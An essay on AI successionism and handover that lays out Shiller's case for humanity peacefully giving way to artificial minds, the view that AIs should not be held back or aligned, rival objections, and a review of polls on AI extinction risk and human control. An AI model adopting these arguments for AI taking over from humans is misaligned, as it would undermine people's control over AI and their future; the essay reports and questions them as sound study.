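# Whether people are honest about human replacement by AI, and why few who favour it say so

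## What does it mean to want AI to replace humans?

AI successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity if it were a worthy successor. People who hold this view usually accept that humans might die out in the process. At least one academic philosopher had defended the view by 2017. In the autumn of 2026, newspaper and newsletter writers and staff at AI companies were arguing about it and about milder, related views.

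Few people say openly that they are successionists. Perhaps those who hold the view keep quiet about it, perhaps hardly anyone holds it, or perhaps most people have never formed an opinion. Telling these explanations apart requires first defining the view, because several related ideas have similar names.

### Replacement, successionism and handover

"Replacement" here means that AI takes humanity's place in shaping the future, and humans die out or cease to matter. People often use the same word for the loss of jobs to AI, which is a different question. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, uses "replacement doctrine" for the expectation that AI will take over many human tasks while civilisation carries on much as before. It puts human extinction under a separate heading. Someone who tells an interviewer that AI will replace people may well mean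 that it will take over their jobs.

Successionism is the view that it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humans if the successors were worthy. The journalist Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox, adds that successionists think it wrong to hold AIs back, or even to align them with human values, since AIs could become morally better than people. Émile Torres quotes her definition in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026).

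Handover is a milder form, in which humans survive but give AI authority over society's main decisions. Marshall (2026) writes in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that the world is approaching a point where such a transfer could happen. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a future in which people live comfortably in a civilisation they no longer steer, and complains that concrete accounts of it are hard to find. She thinks the blogger Scott Alexander prefers a version that goes further, in which people would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once they had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned (that it shared their values).

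Handing control to AI is hard to separate from replacing humans with it, since humans who survive with no say in anything arguably no longer matter. But the motives can be opposite. Teslo met an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He was thinking about how to keep humans alive, and he found this outcome much better than his real fear, that everybody might die. Teslo treats people who would welcome human extinction as a separate and much smaller group.

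### Will, must, may and should

Four people might make different claims about AI replacing humans. Marta predicts that it will happen, as someone might predict that a coastal town will flood. She may be horrified by the prospect, and may think that a treaty could still prevent it. Owen says that nothing people choose to do can stop it. Farid says that it would be acceptable. He would not consider the end of humanity a tragedy if the successors were wise and happy, though he isn't hoping for it. Greta says that it would be good. She prefers it to a future in which humans stay, and might spend her career working to bring it about.

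Only Farid and Greta are successionists. Neither has to agree with Marta or Owen. Greta, for example, can think replacement would be very good but also very unlikely.

In ordinary talk, people slide from the claim that machines could replace humans to the claim that they clearly will, and some then add that maybe they should. David Shapiro (2026), who says he used to think this way, describes the slide in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. He argues that machines could replace humans, because physics sets no ceiling at the human level, and he accepts that they will surpass people at nearly everything that matters. But he rejects the claims that they will or should replace humans, saying that people want to go on existing and that there is no money in a replacement for humanity.

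Definitions of handoverism differ. Michael Parekh's *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026) defines it as the idea that humanity "will, or should" give AI control of its future. Connor Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) defines it as the belief that humanity should. Someone who expects the handover but doesn't want it is a handoverist under Parekh's definition but not Williams's, so two people using different definitions could count very different numbers of handoverists at the same company.

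This confusion matters most for reports about the AI industry. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force behind society. He added, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), that people share the intuition that this is inevitable but do not agree that it is good. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), the published version of the lecture, carries a note that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. If he is right, most people who share the consensus are like Owen, not hidden successionists. The laboratory employee Teslo met was also like Owen. He said that this was not the outcome he preferred, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence,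 meaning AI far more capable than any human.

An interviewer could also easily mistake resignation to a handover for approval of it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, writes that the only less bad alternative to handover he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. Someone who agrees, but believes that companies will build it regardless, could end up working towards a handover without wanting one.

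### The argument for successionism

The basic case is short.

1. What matters morally is minds and what they experience, such as happiness, love and understanding. Belonging to a particular species has no value in itself.
2. AI could have as much of this as humans do, or a great deal more.
3. So if a worthy AI successor took humanity's place, the change would be no loss, and might be a large gain.

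This reasoning is enough to support Farid's view, but Greta's needs a further premise about what people now alive owe to the future. The philosopher Derek Shiller supplies one in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017).

Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, disease and cruelty. He then proposes what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, under which people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are.

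The last clause matters because large decisions alter who meets whom and which children are born, so the people who live in a ruined climate may owe their existence to the policies that ruined it. Most of us still think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for our own economic gain. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this duty not to harm the future has no good reason to reject a duty to benefit it. If a choice determines which population will exist, "lowering" well-being can only mean choosing the worse-off population, and declining to "raise" it means choosing that population too. He also argues that nearly every big policy does some harm in the far future, so if only harms counted, and benefits could never make up for them, almost nothing would be permissible.

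Shiller then argues that human lives fall well short of the best possible lives, and that well-designed artificial creatures could come much closer. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and in Shiller's view they would do more good supporting the artificial creatures. Shiller concludes that once such beings are possible, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and turn its resources over to them.

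His idea is gentler than that phrase sounds. He rules out forcing the change on anyone and does not ask anyone to die. Each human generation might be much smaller than the last, and the final one would have its artificial offspring for company. People who wanted natural children could still have them. He says this would be the good and decent thing for the species to do, but leaves open whether humanity has a duty to do any of it.

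Without the premise about scarce resources, the argument supports making artificial minds but gives no reason to replace humans. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating such beings could make human lives more meaningful, partly because something like human life would then continue after we die. A reader could accept this as a reason to want successors without being a successionist.

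Shiller considers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make life worthwhile. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever limits turn out to be good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already. The second is that medicine might perfect humans instead. He answers that starting afresh will probably be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. The third is that the world would lose variety. He replies that artificial creatures could vary more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain. So replacement, as its best-known academic defence describes it, does not strictly require all humans to disappear.

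### Partiality, empty successors and consent

Many people's first response is that they are allowed to prefer their own kind. Parents don't need proof that their child is better than the neighbour's to put their own first. Shiller regards attachment to the species as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. Scott Alexander tests that comparison in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Suppose conscious aliens, more advanced than humans and with hopes of their own, are coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. Nearly everyone would fight. Alexander doubts that "specieist" is the right word for this, since it would also be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

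The example is persuasive, but only against replacement by force. The aliens are objectionable because they are killers, and Alexander himself ends up resting the case on basic rights to life, liberty and property. He says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI did not use force. Shiller's peaceful dwindling involves no force, so the example is no objection to it. An appeal to partiality has to succeed in this harder case, where no one is wronged and humanity just fades out. The disagreement there looks basic, because some people think that caring about one's own line needs no further justification and others do not. Shapiro adds a narrower point that seems right whichever side one takes, which is that even if machines were superior in some agreed sense, it would not follow that they ought to take over.

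A second reply accepts the first premise but doubts the second, because the successors might have no experiences at all. Alexander imagines an AI that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips without being conscious, and he says the disappearance of consciousness from the universe may be a total loss. Consciousness might accompany all sufficiently clever information processing, or only a small part of it. He would also want the successors to be distinct individuals with something like art and curiosity, and he sees no guarantee of either in a system ruthlessly optimised for one goal.

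Shiller calls doubt about machine consciousness very reasonable, especially the worry that we could never know whether we had made a conscious mind. But he points out that a person who rejects replacement only because of this doubt has not answered the moral question, and would have to reconsider if the doubt went away. Such a person is a conditional successionist. This affects how to interpret surveys, because the same respondent might say no while picturing a chatbot and yes while picturing a civilisation of happy, thoughtful beings.

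Replacement also raises the question of consent. Teslo, writing only about handover, asks where the agreement of most of humanity comes in. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Torres accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's agreement. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres puts the world's population at about 8.3 billion and gives the same figure for the number of people who don't want AI or any other digital successor to take over. The second figure is rhetorical, but Torres is right that a tiny minority of enthusiasts is deciding for everyone.

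The consent objection concerns how replacement might come about, not whether the resulting world would be better. Greta could fully accept it and still favour replacement in principle, while opposing every actual project that might cause it. Shiller's position is close to this, which is awkward for him because if anyone who wishes may go on having children, a single community that maintains its numbers is enough to keep humanity going.

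### Torres's objection to the label

Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of Silicon Valley's visions of the future, objects that the term "AI successionism" picks out one faction and hides a larger one. AI successionists want humans to be displaced by new, autonomous machines, which Torres compares to an invasive species let loose on an island. Many others in the technology world strongly oppose that and hope instead for "posthumans" who descend from us: people who have radically enhanced their bodies, merged with machines, or uploaded their minds to computers. Torres argues that ordinary biological humans disappear in both futures, and that a public alarmed only by the first will overlook the second.

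Torres acknowledges that some people want posthumans to live alongside ordinary humans, and calls this the coexistence view. Torres finds it wholly implausible, arguing that beings with vastly greater minds would not need us and could put our resources to better use.

This is partly convincing, because anyone who asks only about AI successors will miss respondents who would be glad to see humanity give way to uploaded minds. Alexander gives another reason to think the two camps' plans may lead to the same outcome. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a human working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If merging with AI goes the same way, a future planned for enhanced people could end up belonging to machines.

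But Torres includes some people in the larger group only by inference. The claim that coexistence would fail is a forecast, like Marta's, and someone who hopes for coexistence does not want humans gone just because they are wrong about its prospects. Counting such people as secret supporters of extinction again confuses what "will" happen with what "should". They may be naive, but that is different from concealing what they want.

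### Three ways of not being honest

Suppose a programmer at an AI company tells an interviewer that humans must always stay in charge. Her answer might be dishonest in more than one way.

Someone who says it would be bad for AI to replace humans may be lying, and privately think a worthy AI successor would be fine. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give survey answers that others would approve of. It doesn't require an outright lie, since a respondent can also say "no" when she means "perhaps". Preference falsification is a broader term for publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private one because of social pressure, whether in a survey, in a meeting or at a dinner party. Someone who has said nothing because nobody asked her hasn't misled anyone.

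She may be deceiving herself. *The memetics of AI successionism*, by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, suggests that successionism spreads partly because it relieves an inner conflict. People who build a technology they believe is dangerous want a story in which they are the heroes and the future turns out well. Kulveit also argues that questions about the nature of value are so hard that people without philosophical discipline will tend to settle on answers that suit what they already believe. One commenter replied that the same could be said of those who fear AI, who may enjoy feeling that they know a momentous secret. That seems fair, so self-deception could increase the numbers on either side. Our programmer might have talked herself into successionism, or she might hold principles that imply it and have persuaded herself that they don't. Anonymity would not help, because she would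 give the same answer in an interview and on an anonymous form.

Or she may have no settled opinion and make up an answer on the spot, which is called a non-attitude. A person who has never considered whether conscious machines might rightly inherit the Earth will often still answer when asked, and "no" is the easy answer. She isn't hiding anything. She might answer differently next week, or if the question were worded differently, or after an hour reading Shiller's paper.

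## What do people tell pollsters about advanced AI?

Four national polls published in September and October 2026 are the best recent guide to what Americans say about advanced AI. Most respondents said they were worried about it, and large majorities wanted humans to keep control of it and companies to develop it more slowly. The main questions were about danger, control and speed, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what people think about replacement.

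Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that, just before the polls, a researcher had quit the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading American companies to slow down together. Many respondents had probably just heard the people who build AI warn that it could kill everyone.

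### Fear of extinction

The news organisation Politico polled over 2,000 adults that month. Landymore reports that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and that 17% were "almost certain" it could. Another 22% put the risk at very small or nil. Only 26% thought that AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, similarly found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

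Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI, and 33% chose AI agents. So a respondent who worries about human survival may be thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, and may not have considered AI replacing humanity.

People who fear extinction do not always treat it as urgent. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That is far below Politico's two-thirds, but "likely" is a higher bar than a moderate chance, and the poll came before the September warnings. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain (2026) points out in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of all voters thought extinction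 likely but did not name AI as a top issue. They were more than nine-tenths of those who thought it likely.

A voter who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone may care about that and still put the rent and her mother's hospital bills first, because a vote could affect those and she sees no way to stop AI. But it is hard to believe that all the people who answered "likely" had thought it through and firmly expected everyone to die. Some probably had only a vague impression of AI and picked the closest answer.

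### Control and speed

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. NORC drew them from a panel it recruits by random selection, and the margin of sampling error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

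That is a very large majority, though about as many people wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. One respondent, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries. He also mentioned a film in which robots "came back and killed everybody", and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. We can't tell from these remarks what he would think of a peaceful and worthy successor.

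Most people want companies to slow down, but fewer want them to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet they were optimistic about what AI could do for science.

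In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters already preferred a careful approach to AI development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

Politico's poll found more support for a halt than Quinnipiac's did, with 48% agreeing that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a slowdown instead, which may explain much of the difference.

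Politico's 48% support for a pause looks low beside the two-thirds who saw at least a moderate chance of destruction. At least one American in six must have seen such a chance and not backed a pause. Some may think that a pause would only help China, or that nobody could enforce one. Others may want the cures and economic growth enough to take the risk, as people often do with much smaller risks. The group could include successionists, but it would be a mistake to count everyone in it as a secret successionist, because it could also include anyone who, like Owen in the previous section, thinks advanced AI can't be stopped.

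### Letting AI decide

The demand for human control is fairly direct evidence of what people think about handover, since someone who thinks it extremely important that AI stays under human control is presumably against handing the government over to it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an August 2026 survey in which 46% of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Majorities of both Democrats (62%) and Republicans (57%) wanted strict regulation.

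Opinion may differ greatly between countries. Election Law Blog reports an older survey in which about 75% of people in China supported replacing members of parliament with AI, while 60% of Americans opposed it.

People in the two countries were comparing AI with different parliaments. Someone who thinks little of politicians may prefer a machine to them without wanting machines to run everything, and China's parliament has little independent power to give away. The result also concerns only a handover of power, and the Chinese respondents' willingness to lose their legislators is far from a willingness to die out. Still, a 75% majority for any transfer of political authority to AI is a reason not to treat American answers as world opinion. The other polls in this section are all American, and people in countries more enthusiastic about AI may answer a question about replacement differently.

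### Surveys about digital minds

The case for replacement depends on whether machines could have minds that matter morally, which ordinary AI polls rarely cover. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, has asked Americans about it since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Institute defines "sentience" as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

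The 2023 results drew attention because so many people supported bans. That year, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The institute ran two surveys in 2023 and has published figures of 62% and 69% for a ban on sentient AI. One survey focused on morality and the other on risk and safety, which may explain part of the gap. But 71% also agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 38% supported giving them legal rights. Evidently many people think that sentient AI should not be built but would deserve decent treatment if it were.

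*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on the next wave, a November and December 2024 survey of 1,099 adults chosen to match the American population in age, sex, region, race, education and income. Of these, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The institute ran another wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

The institute leaves out everyone who chose "no opinion" when it calculates that 66% would ban sentient AI. That is a sensible way to compare supporters with opponents, but the share of all adults who would ban it is somewhat lower if anyone chose that option.

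The 2024 survey is also good evidence that many people are undecided about the premise of successionism, that AIs can be sentient. When Pauketat and colleagues asked whether sentient AIs were possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were not sure. Asked whether any already existed, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. People who don't know whether a machine could be sentient are unlikely to have a settled opinion on whether sentient machines should replace us.

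*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes one of the institute's 2023 surveys, in which it came closest to asking about human replacement. One question was which universe is better, and "one without humans" was a possible answer. The idea came from a tweet by the writer and video maker Hank Green.

This question measures misanthropy, which a successionist need not share. It does not mention AI, so a respondent who picks the universe without humans may be thinking of whales and undamaged forests. A successionist like Greta, who wants humans to give way to something better, might well pick the other answer, because she need not think the universe would improve if humans vanished and nothing took their place. On Shiller's argument it would probably be worse, since nobody would be left to enjoy the land and energy that humans had given up.

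In the same survey, Pauketat and colleagues asked about uploading human minds into computers. They noted that uploaded people might live longer, use fewer resources and be better able to improve the world, but might also no longer be truly human. They found general opposition to uploading and strong support for banning AI-enhanced humans.

Torres complains that a public alarmed only by AI successors will overlook the people who hope for posthumans. These answers show that Americans disliked the prospect of posthumans too, at least in 2023. But opposing a technology because it would change who we are is different from judging a world in which other people had adopted it and were flourishing. A person could refuse to upload her own mind, as she might refuse to emigrate, without thinking that the people who did so had made the world worse.

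### The question pollsters leave out

It is hard to find a poll with a direct question about whether it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. None of the polls described above includes one.

The way people usually describe the debate over AI may be part of the reason a pollster wouldn't ask whether humans should give way to it. The AI Policy Institute introduced a survey of voters with a summary of the dispute over AI rules (AIPI, 2026). In this summary, some people fear that early rules would sacrifice economic gains and let China get ahead, while others fear cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that nobody can control. Both sides, as the institute describes them, want humans to benefit and disagree about how. A pollster who sees the debate this way has no reason to ask the question, and might expect respondents to find it mad.

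Without a direct question, we can only infer support for replacement from people's fear of AI and their wish to control it, and both are weak evidence. If ten in every hundred Americans would be content for conscious, happy machines to replace humanity, all ten might still tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned about human survival, because they expect the machines that companies are building to be neither conscious nor happy. Or all ten might say that they are not concerned, because they would not count the end of humanity as a loss. The poll could come out at 73% in either case, or if there were no such people at all.

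Poll answers depend heavily on the kind of extinction respondents imagine. "Destroy humanity" and "threaten human survival" suggest killing, which nearly everyone, including Shiller, objects to. Respondents' fear of mass killing doesn't show how they feel about a long, voluntary decline that ends with good successors. They might find that just as appalling, but pollsters would have to ask about it separately to find out.

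Lack of concern is also poor evidence of approval. Most of the 25% in Quinnipiac's poll who were not worried about human survival probably just think that AI won't kill us, which doesn't mean they would accept extinction.

The demand for human control is similarly weak evidence of opposition to replacement. A conditional successionist has a strong reason to want control now, because without it humanity might lose its place to something cruel or empty. Such a person could sincerely tell the Associated Press that human control is extremely important while hoping that our descendants will one day give it up. So the 8 in 10 who want control need not all oppose replacement. The other 2 in 10 don't all favour replacement either, since they include people who think control is only somewhat important and may include some who want control but don't trust the government to provide it.

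Support for a ban on sentient AI is better evidence than either. Shiller's argument depends on machines being conscious, so a lasting ban would prevent any worthy successors from existing. If two-thirds of those with an opinion want to prevent such machines from existing, few can be hoping for them to take over. This evidence is also imperfect, because some people might support a ban to spare machines from suffering, and they could change their minds if shown that the machines would be happy.

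So it is very unlikely that a large part of the American public actively wants replacement, if people are answering sincerely. It is much less clear how many would merely accept it, as Farid would. Some evidence suggests that most people do not see creating new minds as wrong in principle. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. In the same survey, 65.9% agreed that AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits, while 64.4% thought it would become too difficult to say what is human and what is not. These people were probably thinking of better medicines and convincing chatbots, but a public that thought of humanity as sacred and fixed would surely have answered differently.

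A direct question would have to specify what the polls leave vague: that the successors were conscious and lived well, that nobody had been killed, and that humans had either dwindled away or stopped mattering. Respondents would then choose between good, acceptable, bad and no opinion. Few would have considered such a case before, and their answers might depend heavily on small changes in wording. The question would still be worth asking, in several different wordings.

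### Which groups are least opposed

For now, the differences between groups can show only who is least wary of AI in general. The table lists the clearest differences, with the less wary group first.

| What people said | Less wary | More wary |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity (Landymore) | Trump voters, 60% | Harris voters, 70% |
| AI is advanced enough to pause (Landymore) | Trump voters, 44% | Harris voters, 58% |
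| AI is developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders) | Republicans, about half | Democrats, about three-quarters |
| Support for banning sentient AI (Pauketat and colleagues) | Users of a survey website, 57% | Nationally representative sample, 66% |

Older people are less worried about AI than young people. In the Associated Press poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or over. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, found that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to cut jobs and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic.

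In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the possible end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. The two groups differed less on how likely they thought extinction was, so some older people apparently saw much the same danger as the young but worried about it less. They might be more willing to accept human extinction, but a simpler explanation is that they didn't expect to live to see it.

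Republicans are less wary than Democrats on most of these measures, and they have recently become more trusting. In late 2024, according to Rutgers University, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. The parties reversed in under two years while overall confidence hardly changed, so the shift probably has more to do with which party is in power than with deep beliefs about AI.

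Republican confidence doesn't look like sympathy for replacement either. In Politico's poll, 40% of Trump voters but only 28% of Harris voters wanted to continue building powerful AI for its potential benefits. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress economic growth and competition with countries like China. These are reasons to want AI to make Americans richer and stronger, which is very different from successionism.

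There is less evidence on sex. Pauketat and colleagues found that gender was among the most consistent predictors of attitudes to AI in 2023, along with age, politics, religion and exposure to stories about AI. In the Fox News poll, majorities in every group wanted caution, and Balara names women and Democrats among the groups that stood out. These results fit the common finding that men are less wary of AI than women, but they don't show whether men are more willing to be replaced.

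People who use AI tend to expect less harm from it. YouGov (2026) found in March that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62% of those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves. Even so, 48% of daily users in the Rutgers survey said they were worried about AI.

The table's last row compares the 2024 national sample with 1,510 people whom Pauketat and colleagues surveyed the same year through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The Prolific participants knew AI far better, and 64% of them had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample. They were also more educated, more liberal and less religious. They saw less risk in AI but showed less moral concern for it.

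Successionism requires a high opinion of machine minds, and the less fearful group had a lower opinion of them than the general public did. But among respondents to the 2023 survey, those who saw more of a mind in AI tended to fear it less. Pauketat and colleagues also found no clear connection between believing that AIs should be subservient to humans and either fearing AI or being concerned for its welfare. A respondent could believe that machines have feelings, not fear them, and still want them to obey humans.

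The two 2024 samples differed in how cautious they were about sentient AI, and background differences such as age, politics and exposure to AI together explained less than a tenth of that gap. Researchers who asked Prolific users about replacement therefore could not simply adjust the results to match the country. They would probably underestimate opposition to sentient successors, and could not reliably tell by how much.

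## How much do the answers depend on how the question is put?

In April 2023, YouGov tested whether the wording of its poll question had inflated Americans' support for pausing AI. More than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems, and YouGov had found that 69% of adults supported one. But its question had quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks" and no other opinion. For a second poll, YouGov randomly split 1,000 people into three groups and gave each group a different version of the question.

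The first group read only a question about a six-month pause, and 57% supported the pause while 22% opposed it. The second read the original wording, with the letter and its warning, and 61% were in favour and 19% against. The third also read the critics' reply, that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could do enormous good, and 60% were in favour and 20% against.

So the arguments made almost no difference. The test wasn't very sensitive, since with about 330 people in each group chance alone could produce a gap of seven points, but people were clearly not just echoing whatever they had last read. Support shifted more between two polls that asked the original question in the same words, falling from 69% in the first to 61% in the second, later the same month. This was perhaps because the letter was no longer fresh news or because different questions came before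 the original one.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried a more neutral version that April. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not, and it let them choose a neutral answer. Support fell to 51%, still about twice the 25% who were opposed.

Concern about extinction was steadier still, with 46% very or somewhat concerned in both polls. In the first, YouGov asked about extinction after questions on AI overtaking human intelligence and on the pause, which might have frightened people. In the second, it dropped the intelligence question, moved the pause question later, and began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause. It listed AI among nine possible causes and let people say that AI could not end the human race.

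These polls were taken when ChatGPT was less than five months old, and many respondents had probably never used it. But a recent experiment also found that small changes in wording matter little. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues had 815 Americans answer questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and answer similar questions again (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think" and make decisions. Others read the same articles with the human-like language edited out, so these versions said that nobody fully understands the "mechanisms" behind the models. The two groups' views on losing control of AI, on machines replacing workers and on AI's effect on society changed by about the same amount.

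A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and trusted safety testing less, though their answers about losing human control did not clearly change. So when a pollster asks about replacement, the choice between "machines" and "beings" probably matters less than what the question leads people to picture.

### What people picture

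Two large polls in 2025 gave very different impressions of American opinion. Ipsos found the country evenly split, with 42% thinking AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 41% thinking the reverse. Pew found that 50% were concerned about AI and 10% were excited.

Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter article, attributes the contrast to what each pollster asked. Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", which brings to mind things a person can use and judge. Pew asked how people felt, and someone can feel uneasy about a technology she finds useful every day, so the two results could both be right.

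Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 adults in October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask about their answers to find out what they had in mind. Most were thinking of tools like ChatGPT. Others pictured search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some imagined something futuristic they had never used. Overall, 50% agreed that the benefits were greater and 20% disagreed.

The answers differed sharply depending on whether people had considered society. Among those who thought only about effects on individuals like themselves, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

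Second Raven goes too far in concluding that what people were thinking about determined their answers, because people weren't randomly assigned to think about one thing or another. Someone who already dislikes AI may bring up job losses when an interviewer asks for an explanation. Ipsos also found twice as much disagreement as Second Raven using the same wording, so something else differed between the surveys, perhaps the answer options.

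Other polls do support the basic point. In early 2026, YouGov asked the same people about AI's effect on their own lives and on society. For their own lives, 30% called the effect positive and 26% negative, but for society, 29% called it positive and 43% negative. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 54% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education, while 59% expected more good than harm in medical advances.

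A few words describing AI may have an even larger effect. Monmouth University found in early 2023 that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities suspects made people imagine something hostile. The two surveys also offered different answer options, so the description can't account for the whole gap.

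The steady 46% who were concerned about extinction is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Rethink Priorities points out, "concerned" could mean that people thought extinction likely, thought it would be terrible, or were losing sleep over it. When it asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, 72% said only a little or not at all. When it asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, only 4% chose AI.

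If people asked about useful products can think of anything from a fitness tracker to a robot, people asked about AI replacing humanity will surely imagine at least as wide a range of things. Those who agree that replacement would be bad may therefore be rejecting different things.

### Extinction with and without a good future

The best evidence on how description changes people's judgement of human extinction comes from Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes:

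- (A) There is no catastrophe.
- (B) A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- (C) A catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Participants ranked the outcomes. Those who put A first and C last then said whether the difference was greater between A and B or between B and C. Far more people die in the step from A to B than in the step from B to C, but B leaves survivors who could rebuild, whereas C ends the human future. The researchers describe people who think the second difference is greater as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

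They gave other groups different versions. One replaced people with zebras. Another replaced death with sterility, so that 80% or 100% of people could no longer have children. In a third, they kept the original outcomes but asked participants to remember the long-term consequences. In the last, they told participants that, if humanity survived, it would go on for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or sadness. In outcome B, humanity would reach this world after recovering from the catastrophe. In outcome C, there would be no more humans, and all human knowledge and culture would be lost.

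The table shows how many people found extinction uniquely bad in each version. Schubert and colleagues tested only two of the versions on Oxford students and on people who considered reducing the risk of extinction the most important cause.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Risk reducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
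| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

One extra paragraph about the future turned a minority of under a quarter into a majority of at least two-thirds. This effect was far larger than any in the pause experiment. YouGov's versions gave people arguments about the same pause, whereas the promise of a wonderful future changes what humanity stands to lose, so people were right to answer differently. The reminder is more troubling because it contained nothing they couldn't have worked out for themselves, yet it doubled the share in both countries. Schubert and colleagues infer that the original answers partly reflect a failure to think about the long term and may not be people's considered views.

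The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order, including 17% of the British group that read the original version. Some of these people probably answered carelessly. Others may have thought it kinder for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in a ruined world. Those left out would also include anyone who would welcome human extinction, so the table has no data on the people most likely to be successionists.

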